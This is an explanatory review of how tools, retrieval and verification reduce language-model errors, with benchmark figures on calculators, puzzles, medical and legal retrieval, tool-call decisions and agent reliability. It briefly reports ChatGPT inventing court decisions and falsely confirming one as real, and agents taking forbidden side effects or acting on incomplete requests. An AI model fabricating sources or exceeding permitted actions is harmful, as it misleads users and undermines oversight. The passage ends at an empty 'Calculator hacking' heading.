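Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool can let a model produce solutions it could not otherwise have written, rather than just making right answers more frequent. They start from an earlier theorem that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for right answers, can only shift probability among solutions the model could already produce.

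Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model writes the solution y to a problem x, where y includes any output from a tool. Lin and Xu define the model's empirical support as the set of solutions whose probability reaches some threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

They then construct a problem for which this set is larger with a tool. Suppose that the solution has to contain the output of a function H, which is m bits long and looks random, like the hash functions used in cryptography. The tool computes H exactly. Without it, the model has to guess, and a guess is right with probability 2^(−m). If q is the probability without the tool and the two models are otherwise identical, then

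q(y | x) = p(y | x) × 2^(−m)

For a 256-bit output, a common length, the last factor is about 10^(−77). At any threshold between the two probabilities, only the model with the tool can reach the solution.

Lin and Xu also have to show that a model with a tool can still produce every solution it could produce without one. They argue that it can always choose not to call the tool. This part of the proof is weaker, because it shows that each of those solutions keeps a nonzero probability, but not that the probability stays above ε. A model that uses its attempts on tool calls may produce its old solutions less often, so the theorem does not guarantee that access to a tool never does harm.

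The hash function is also a poor stand-in for a calculator, because a model can work out a product in writing but can only guess a hash. Lin and Xu's second argument, about token efficiency, applies better to calculators. A Python loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas in words the model would have to write out every test. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes one line of code, but writing out every step takes a number of tokens that grows in proportion to n³. They call a strategy feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model has a nonzero probability of writing a version of it that uses at most B tokens. For every budget, there is then a problem size at which only the program fits.

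Kreitner and colleagues' measured token counts suggest that this limit is close. At 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers only 3 to 20 long calculations, fewer than a modest spreadsheet contains.

The argument assumes that the tool always returns the same correct output for the same call, and that the underlying model is the same with and without the tool. It also assumes that the program stays short as the problem grows, which requires the interpreter to read large inputs from a file. If the model had to type in a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, the program would contain a million coefficients. Running time doesn't count toward the budget, so a three-line program that tries every possible combination is feasible by this definition even if it would never finish. Finally, the theorem shows which solutions the model can reach with a probability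 above zero, but that probability may be tiny.

### Calculation errors and planning errors

Countdown puzzles let researchers separate mistakes in arithmetic from mistakes in planning. The player must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on worked examples, then counted a calculation error if any arithmetic step in its reasoning was wrong and a planning error if its final expression missed the target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors were much more common with four.

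Xu and Wang then gave the model a calculator, which it could call in the middle of its reasoning, and tested it on 1,024 new puzzles:

| Training | Solved without calculator | Solved with calculator | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 26.4% | 35.8% | 13% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% | 12% |

The reported gain is roughly 10 points, but after reinforcement learning it is that large only if the model with the calculator trains for twice as long. With equal training, the gain is 6 points. Either way, the calculator removed only about an eighth of the failures, although calculation errors were common. One reason is that an attempt can contain other errors as well as calculation errors. Another is that the model made only about one tool call per puzzle, so it still did most of the arithmetic itself.

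The puzzle with the target 44 shows the overlap. The model without a calculator failed in all 16 attempts. In one, it wrote that −5 + 11 is −4, and a few lines later that it is 6, but neither result mattered because the model never combined 99 − 11 with 48 − 46. The model with the calculator succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts. In the successful attempt that Xu and Wang print, it found the right combination by itself and used the calculator only to confirm the answer.

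Results from repeated attempts give some support to Lin and Xu's claim that tools widen the range of possible solutions. After equal amounts of reinforcement learning, the model solved 66.6% of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts without the calculator and 74.0% with it. If the calculator had only made the same solutions more frequent, this 7.4-point gap should have been smaller than the 6-point gap for single attempts.

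Code can also check a solution after the model has written it. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, built a system that divides a solution into claims and checks them in order. When a claim requires exact computation, the system runs a Python program, an algebra package or a solver for logical constraints. If a claim fails, the model redoes the solution from that point. One of the claims may be that the list of answers is complete, so the system can notice a missing answer, which substituting the listed answers into the problem would not reveal.

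Across 170 competition problems and four models, average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%. The system corrected 152 wrong answers and changed 5 right ones to wrong ones. The best competing method, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer in words, reached 50.3%. Tools may not explain the whole gap, because on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the four models, the system used about 89,000 tokens per problem and its competitor about 36,000. A narrower comparison in the same experiments added feedback from a Python tool to ProgCo, which checks answers with a verification program, and average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.4%. In all these methods the model still decides what to check, so an answer based on a misreading of the problem can pass every test.

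### Legal moves and right moves

Accuracy can fall even when one type of error is completely eliminated. One example involves Bridges, a logic puzzle in which the player joins numbered islands on a grid. Each island must have as many bridges as its number, bridges may not cross, and all the islands must be connected. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles, with and without a program that kept track of the board.

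The program offered several tools. One placed bridges and rejected any move that broke the rules. Another drew the current board in text characters. The others returned facts as plain data: how many bridges each island still needed, which moves were legal, which islands were already connected, and which links could join separate groups. None suggested a move. On the medium puzzles, the full set of tools eliminated invalid boards, which had made up 10% of the model's answers, and raised accuracy from 80% to 92%.

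On the hard puzzles Maniparambil and colleagues added the tools one at a time:

| Tools available | Solved | Valid boards | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 25,640 |
| Moves and drawing | 26% | 96% | 28,308 |
| + bridges still needed | 42% | 100% | 22,784 |
| + legal moves | 44% | 100% | 19,570 |
| + connected groups | 48% | 98% | 18,030 |
| + possible links (full set) | 50% | 100% | 17,571 |
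| Moves and bridges still needed, no drawing | 46% | 100% | 27,301 |
| Full set without drawing | 50% | 100% | 22,294 |

With only the move tool and the drawing, the model solved fewer puzzles than it had without any tools. The share of answers that broke a rule fell from 50% to 4%, while the share that were legal but wrong rose from 10% to 70%. The move tool blocks illegal moves, but it does not check whether a legal move leads to a dead end.

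That explains the lack of improvement but not the decline, which Maniparambil and colleagues attribute to the back-and-forth with the program. The model would make a move and then backtrack, and each exchange added text to its context. It requested the drawing 12.5 times per puzzle on average but could not read it reliably. To count an island's bridges from the drawing, the model has to check four directions and interpret the characters for single and double bridges. The list of bridges still needed gives the same information as numbers, and adding it raised accuracy by 16 points, more than any other tool. When the model had that list, removing the drawing raised accuracy from 42% to 46%.

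Without tools, the model usually turned the drawing into equations, one for each island, and then worked on the equations without returning to the drawing. The researchers infer that this conversion is its weak point, which may explain why numbers help. Tools that return plain data do the conversion for the model, while the drawing leaves the model to do it again.

With 50 puzzles per row, some of these differences are too small to trust. A difference of four percentage points is two puzzles, and even the fall from 40% to 26% is only seven. The rise from 26% to 50% and the near-elimination of invalid boards are more reliable. The experiment covers one model and one type of puzzle.

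Estimates of a tool's coverage also need care, because how often an error appears may not reflect how much it lowers accuracy. In the same paper, Maniparambil and colleagues had another model label the mistakes in 455 failed attempts at five types of puzzle. Rule violations appeared in only 4% of the attempts, while repeated lines of reasoning appeared in 33%. They then inserted each kind of mistake into partly solved Bridges puzzles. A single rule violation cut accuracy from 66.2% to 55.6%, but repetition had no clear effect. A developer who relied on the label counts alone would have given repetition priority over rule violations.

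A simpler change, reformatting the puzzles, helped more than either advice or tools. An instruction to check each island's bridge count at the end lowered accuracy on the hard puzzles from 40% to 24%. But when the researchers presented the same puzzles as rows of comma-separated numbers instead of a drawing, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 74% of them without any tools, compared with 50% with the full set of tools. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 22% to 86%. On Undead, however, a puzzle about lines of sight between mirrors, the new format cut DeepSeek's accuracy across all difficulty levels from 44% to 18%.

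## Retrieval of documents and facts

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the model's context. For example, it can look up a nurse's salary on the hospital's new pay scale. A calculator cannot do this, although it can apply a 7.5% rise to her salary without error.

### From a question to a cited answer

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard design. A developer splits the documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector q in the same way and typically scores each passage vector d by the cosine of the angle between the two:

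similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The passages with the highest scores go into the model's context with the question, and the model writes its answer. Many newer systems leave the searching to the model, which writes its own queries and can search again if the results are poor. Either way, each step can introduce its own error:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Form a query | The model asks for this year's salary at the nurse's grade | It leaves out the year or the grade |
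| Search | The system finds the new pay table | Nobody has added the new table to the collection |
| Rank | The new table comes first | Last year's table scores higher |
| Read | The model finds the row for her grade | It takes the figure from the row below |
| Answer | The model gives the figure in the table | It gives the figure it remembers from training |
| Cite | The model links to the table | It links to a page without the figure |

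If each of the six steps works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works only 89% of the time.

Ranking is a particular weakness because the similarity score measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the query, not whether it is true or current. For example, last year's pay table and this year's share almost every word, so their vectors are nearly identical. On the open web, the best match may also be wrong or contain text written to mislead the model.

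Models make reading errors even when they have the right document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a group of factuality tests from Google, measured these errors separately. Each prompt included a document of up to 32,000 tokens and told the model to answer from it alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 74.2%, and GPT-5 scored 69.6%. The answers were long, which leaves more room for unsupported statements than a single figure, such as a salary, does.

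### Why rare facts resist scaling

A model may not learn a fact that appears only once or twice in its training data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues analyzed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help a model work out anyone else's. They proved that a model fresh from pretraining gets such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly

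n₁ / N

where N is the number of training statements of this kind and n₁ is the number whose fact appears exactly once. The full theorem subtracts a few correction terms, which are small when there is a lot of data, many possible wrong answers, and a model whose probabilities are well calibrated.

The proof builds on the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next statement from the same source is about someone whose birthday the text doesn't give is about 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. The model can only guess those birthdays, and it will nearly always be wrong. The bound does not depend on the size of the network. More text helps with the facts it repeats, but it also adds new facts that appear only once.

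Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured the same problem in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Extending the trend, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many, to match a strong system trained for the task. With retrieved passages, accuracy depended much less on how common a fact was.

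That extrapolation extends far beyond the data and assumes a fixed training recipe. Recent models have improved faster. The memory test in FACTS contains 2,104 questions that five open models had all failed, although every answer is in Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of them correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4%, so failures fell by about a third in one generation.

The theorem also has a loophole, since a model that says "I don't know" makes no error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The small reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got slightly fewer right, 22%, but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Wrong answers fell by nearly two thirds without a search or any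 gain in knowledge. The full-size gpt-5-thinking got 55% right, but it also got 40% wrong, more than gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Developers do not always make models more likely to decline. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way researchers score them. On most benchmarks, a guess may earn a point, but admitting ignorance never does. Refusing to answer the nurse is better than giving her the wrong salary figure, but only retrieval can give her the right one.

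### Error rates with and without search

OpenAI has published some of the clearest measurements of what search adds. It gave several models prompts from two public tests, LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about particular people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI used o3, itself one of the models tested, to list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web. The percentages below are shares of claims that were wrong. They come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support.)

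| Model and prompts | Without browsing | With browsing | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| gpt-5-thinking, people and places | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| gpt-5-thinking, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| o3, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 24% |
| o3, people and places | 7.9% | 5.1% | 35% |
| o3, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles that a model may have seen only once. Even there, it gained about 0.6 of a nine. Replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking cut the error on biographies from 24.2% to 3.7% without any search, a larger improvement than giving o3 a browser. The lowest error rates came from combining better training with retrieval.

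An error rate as low as 1% is hard to measure because some of the apparent errors may be the grader's mistakes. The grader also checks claims against the same web that the browsing model reads, so both may accept a false claim from a web page.

Error rates were higher on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking were wrong, as were 9.6% of those from gpt-5-main, the faster model that answered most questions. The rates for their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o, were 12.7% and 12.9%. OpenAI gives no rates without browsing for these prompts, and the rates from the public tests cannot be substituted because those tests use different prompts. With browsing enabled, the models could search but may not always have done so.

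A model graded these answers too. People who checked a sample of its grades agreed with 75% of them, although OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The same model can get very different scores in different reports. According to AIgazine's summary of figures that OpenAI released in December 2025, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, a quarter of the August figure, but 7.3% of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 4.8% in August. The new GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. A long answer makes many claims, so it is much more likely to contain an error than any single claim is.

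OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in five fields, including law and finance. Later reports focus on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of such prompts, one of which consists of medical, legal and financial questions. This is a gain of 0.4 of a nine, but the comparison does not separate the effect of search from that of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as wrong.

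FACTS allows a comparison across companies. Its search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. In this table, the answers that are neither right nor wrong are ones the model declined to give:

| Model | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With search: right | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22% | 83.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 35% | 63.9% | 24% |
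| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31% | 77.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 56% | 73.2% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 69% | 66.2% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16% | 67.9% | 10% |

The best and worst of these models are 60 points apart when they answer from memory and 20 points apart when they can search. With search, GPT-5 mini beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets nearly four times as many facts right in the memory test. A small model with a search engine can therefore make up for having memorized far fewer facts. The table does not show how much search helps any one model, because the two tests use different questions. Most of the search questions need several lookups in a row, and the researchers removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

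One part of the search test allows a direct comparison of results with and without search. It contains questions such as the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, where the model must first work out who the spouse is. If it picks the wrong person, it will retrieve an accurate page about someone else. Gemini models available when Cheng and colleagues wrote these questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Search removed only about a ninth of the failures, although the facts came from Wikipedia.

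### When retrieval makes answers worse

Kim and colleagues examined each step of retrieval for medical questions. Eighteen medical experts checked 800 answers by two older models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the 200 questions came from real patients and the other half from material in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question once without retrieval and once with 16 retrieved passages from sources such as research papers, textbooks and clinical guidelines.

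| What the experts measured | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Essential facts that the passages contained | 33% | 33% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Answers with no factual error, from memory | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

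Most of the problem arose in retrieval, before the models wrote anything. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. The passages together held only a third of the facts that a good answer needed, so even a model that used them perfectly would have had to supply the rest from memory. In the terms of the pay example, retrieval covered at most about a third.

The irrelevant passages also lowered accuracy, especially for the small model. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the difference was less than two percentage points.

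The evidence that retrieval did not help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt GPT-4o. The drop from 68% to 62% amounts to 12 of 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error. On the full set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%.

Two changes to the search steps worked better. One was a filter, trained on the experts' verdicts, that discarded irrelevant passages. The other used the model's first draft answer as a new search query, since a draft diagnosis contains medical terms that a patient's description lacks. With both, Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the same questions and nothing on three easier sets, where it already scored 86% or more without retrieval. These results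 are the best from tests with several different numbers of retrieved passages, so a hospital that had to choose the number in advance might gain less.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that search helps weaker models more. They planted factual errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to questions, then asked models to find them. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on the English texts and Qwen3-8B scored 53.8%, barely better than guessing. Search results improved the average performance of five Qwen3 models at detecting, locating and correcting the errors. With search, the weaker models could still fall short of the best models without it.

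This seems to conflict with FACTS, where search brought small models close to large ones. A likely reason for the difference is that a question tells the model what to look up. A passage with a planted error contains dozens of names and dates, and the model has to suspect the incorrect one or check them all. It then has to notice that a search result contradicts the text. FACTS measures the kind of help a nurse needs when she asks what her salary is, but a manager who asks whether a ten-page pay policy contains mistakes needs the model to find them without being told where to look.

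### Legal research

Law is a demanding test for retrieval, because lawyers have to support almost every statement with a source and courts punish them for citing false sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that relied on six decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined them $5,000.

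Legal publishers responded with tools that search their own databases of real cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the 2024 versions of three of these tools. They wrote 202 questions, including some that depended on a particular jurisdiction or date and others that rested on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

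The legal research tools Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database. The best tools cut GPT-4's error rate by a factor of about 2.5, or 0.4 of a nine (one nine is a tenfold reduction). Some of that reduction came from giving less complete answers, since Ask Practical Law AI answered more than 60% of the questions incompletely.

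The mistakes show how retrieval fails in law. When asked about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the one from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and closely matches the question, so an ordinary similarity search will rank it highly. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the decision that legalized same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise (she had joined the majority) and added further false details.

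Newer results look better, though they measure something else. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on legal research questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as the specialist tools, but the specialist tools were better at citing authoritative sources. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose tools the Stanford study tested, did not take part, so the comparison cannot show whether those tools have improved.

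### Checking a citation

A program can check some parts of a citation almost perfectly, but others need judgment. Suppose a brief cites a decision, quotes a sentence from it, and states what the court decided.

Looking up a cited decision can show whether it exists. A search of a complete court database would have exposed all six invented decisions in *Mata*. The search must compare the names as well as the reference number, because the volume and page that ChatGPT gave for one invented case fell inside a real, unrelated decision. If it does, the rate at which invented decisions are accepted can be close to zero at any model size. The search may still reject real decisions, since a database may lack very recent or unpublished ones.

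How many errors this check removes depends on where the citations come from. Models that cite from memory invent many of them. According to a *Nature* report reposted by Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its academic citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o. Models with retrieval still invent some citations. In the medical experiment, 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's came from outside the retrieved passages. Of these outside references, the researchers could not find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. A developer can block invented citations by accepting only citations to documents that the search returned, but this also rejects some real ones.

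Checking that cited cases exist will catch few errors in a tool that already links its citations to real cases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a link to a real case can satisfy that description even if the answer misstates the case. *Casey*, which has been overruled, would also pass the check. To catch reliance on an overruled case, a lawyer uses a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. This is also a lookup, but it depends on editors recording the later decision and interpreting it correctly.

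A program can check a quotation from a court decision by string comparison. It removes differences in spacing and punctuation, allows for marked omissions, and searches the decision for the remaining words. If they are there, the quotation is genuine. But this check does not show whether the quoted sentence comes from a dissent, or whether the judge retracts it in the next sentence. It can also reject genuine quotations if the decision was badly scanned.

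To judge whether the decision supports the statement, a person or a model has to read and interpret both. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model makes this kind of judgment. The model compared 6,921 claims from AI-written answers with their source documents, which were not legal texts. Human annotators had marked 1,206 of the claims, or 17.4%, as at least partly unsupported.

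The model caught 1,035 of the unsupported claims and missed 171, a false acceptance rate of 14%. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, a false rejection rate of 27%, so 60% of its warnings were false alarms. Of the claims it accepted, 3.9% were unsupported, a gain of about two thirds of a nine.

To see how the checks combine, suppose a law firm's drafts contain 100 bad citations. In 40 the case does not exist, in 10 the quotation is wrong, and in 50 a real case does not support the statement. Perfect lookups and string comparisons would remove the first two kinds, a gain of 0.3 of a nine. A support check as good as the Qwen model would let through 7 of the other 50, for a total gain of more than one nine, but it would also send over a quarter of the good citations back to a lawyer. If the firm switched to a tool that never invents cases, the lookups would lose most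 of their value, and catching nearly all the remaining errors would depend on the support check.

Correcting an unsupported claim automatically is harder still. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried three methods: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source confirmed only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while the model's rewrite kept the supported one. In another answer, the replacement method swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for an accurate but irrelevant sentence about its menu.

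Three AI judges all flagged the fewest unsupported statements after deletion, but deletion kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. The judges disagreed widely about how much unsupported content remained. After rewriting, one flagged it in 65% of the answers and another in 98%.

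## Errors in calling a tool and reading its result

A calculator correctly multiplies any numbers it receives, but the model has to call a tool when one is needed, select the calculator, fill in the arguments (the values in the request) and use the result. A mistake at any of these steps can deprive the user of the calculator's accuracy.

### The chance that a correct result reaches the user

Suppose a nurse asks what her salary will be after a 7.5% rise. The model might work out the sum unaided, search the web instead of opening the calculator, enter her monthly pay, or report the size of the rise as her new salary. The chance that it avoids all four mistakes is a product:

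P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

To use a tool successfully, a model must make the call, choose the right tool, fill in the right arguments and use the result correctly. If each step has a 99% chance of going well, given that the earlier steps did, the chance that all four go well is about 96%. For that chance to reach 99.9%, each step would need a chance of about 99.975%.

Mistakes in calling a tool make little difference when tools cover few of the errors, but they limit how far the error rate can fall once tools cover nearly all of them. In the pay example, the calculator corrects only arithmetic errors, so using it correctly 96% of the time instead of always raises the total error only from 6% to about 6.2%. If the hospital had tools for every kind of error, the same 96% would leave an error of 0.4% instead of zero.

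The product can differ from the accuracy of the final answer. A model that skips the calculator may still get the sum right, and a bad call can lead a model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without the tool.

### Missing and needless calls

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested the decision to call by giving models the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with a free choice. In one task, seven models described 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. Another model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. These are the results for five of the seven:

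| Model | No search | Free choice | Share searched by choice | Forced search | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched unless forced to, which lowered its score by 13 points. With forced search it came within 3 points of GPT-5.5, so most of its disadvantage came from not calling the search tool. Llama, the smallest model, always searched but still finished 16 points behind GPT-5.5.

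Forced search scores below the last column because searching makes some answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the subjects well from memory, and searching worsened 48 of those descriptions. Searching improved 154 of the other 350. The hindsight score somewhat overstates what better decisions about when to search could achieve, because it takes the better of two answers to each question and some of the differences between them are due to chance.

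The smallest model also failed with a calculator, a simpler tool than a search engine. On GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school math problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 97% of problems and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues limited it to calling the calculator on a fifth of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator's answers were correct, but the model often failed to work them into its solution. GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator on 31% of the same problems and got 65% right. The researchers capped responses at 512 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. On plain multiplication, where the calculator's output is the whole answer, a successful call usually removed the error.

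Model size alone does not predict whether a model will tend to skip tool calls it needs or make calls it doesn't need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a call as necessary only if the particular model cannot solve the problem without it. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call in 39.0% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 30.1% and Qwen3-4B in 14.5%. Qwen3-8B mostly erred in the other direction, making needless calls in 38.2% of cases. Both Qwen models reversed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Qwen3-8B more often missed necessary calls and Qwen3-4B more often made needless ones.

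An unnecessary calculator call does little harm, but an unnecessary call that acts on the world can do more. Another paper, also titled *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), found that six models called tools accurately when a call was appropriate but were much worse at refraining when it was not. In its example, a user makes a Spotify request without naming a song or device, and the model calls the tool instead of asking for the missing details.

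### Wrong arguments and failed calls

A call can have the right format and still contain the wrong value. *Control Under Compression* (2026), a study of agents that do tasks such as managing calendars and handling refunds, counts such a call as a failure. It also counts a correct final answer as a failure if the agent reached it through a forbidden side effect.

Calls that produce an error message are easier to notice, but they can still lead to a wrong answer. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Solutions with a wrong final answer contained 14.6 failed calls on average, compared with 2.0 for those with a right answer. The model usually repaired a failed call within a few turns or not at all.

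Hard problems probably cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so the comparison does not prove that failed calls cause wrong answers. The researchers' remedy gives better evidence. Their system deletes failed calls from the model's context once a later call succeeds. If the model gets stuck, the system goes back and has it write a new call, and after repeated failures it tells the model to reason without the tool for a while. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and its calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2 per problem. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 71.7% without this help and 76.0% with it. Better handling of failed calls raised the smaller model's accuracy about as much as nearly doubling its size.

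### Success on repeated attempts

Most tests of tool-using agents score a whole task, which combines the four points with planning and following rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The customer may want an earlier flight, for example, and the agent has to follow the company's policy when arranging it.

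τ-bench also introduced a stricter score, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes the original result for GPT-4o on the shop tasks: 61% on one attempt and 25% on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, eight successes in a row would have happened only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

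Newer models do much better on these tasks. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model scored 79.5% on the airline tasks, and Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, says frontier models routinely pass 80% on the older sets. Sierra's harder successor to the benchmark requires the agent to find the relevant information in a collection of documents. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of single attempts, and on all four attempts at a task 20.6% of the time. When Sierra first released the test, even agents that were given the right documents succeeded only about 40% of the time, so most failures came from what the agents did with the documents. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists a best score of 51.3% on the benchmark's banking tasks, from Qwen3.8 Max.

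Two other benchmarks show the same gap between occasional and dependable success. In *E-Bench* (2026), a task counts only if the agent makes exactly the right changes to a product's data. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 57.6% all three times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 |
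|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, solved slightly more tasks at least once than GPT-5.6 Sol but was half as likely to solve a task on all 20 attempts. A business cannot easily use those occasional successes, because each failed attempt may already have changed a customer's order. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 46.9% on all 20 attempts and Claude Opus 5 reached 47.5%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's figure. Astra's average on a single attempt was only 58.3%, so most of its failures must be on tasks that it repeatedly gets wrong. Reliability with tools is improving from one generation to the next, but these scores are still far below 90%.

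### Calculator hacking

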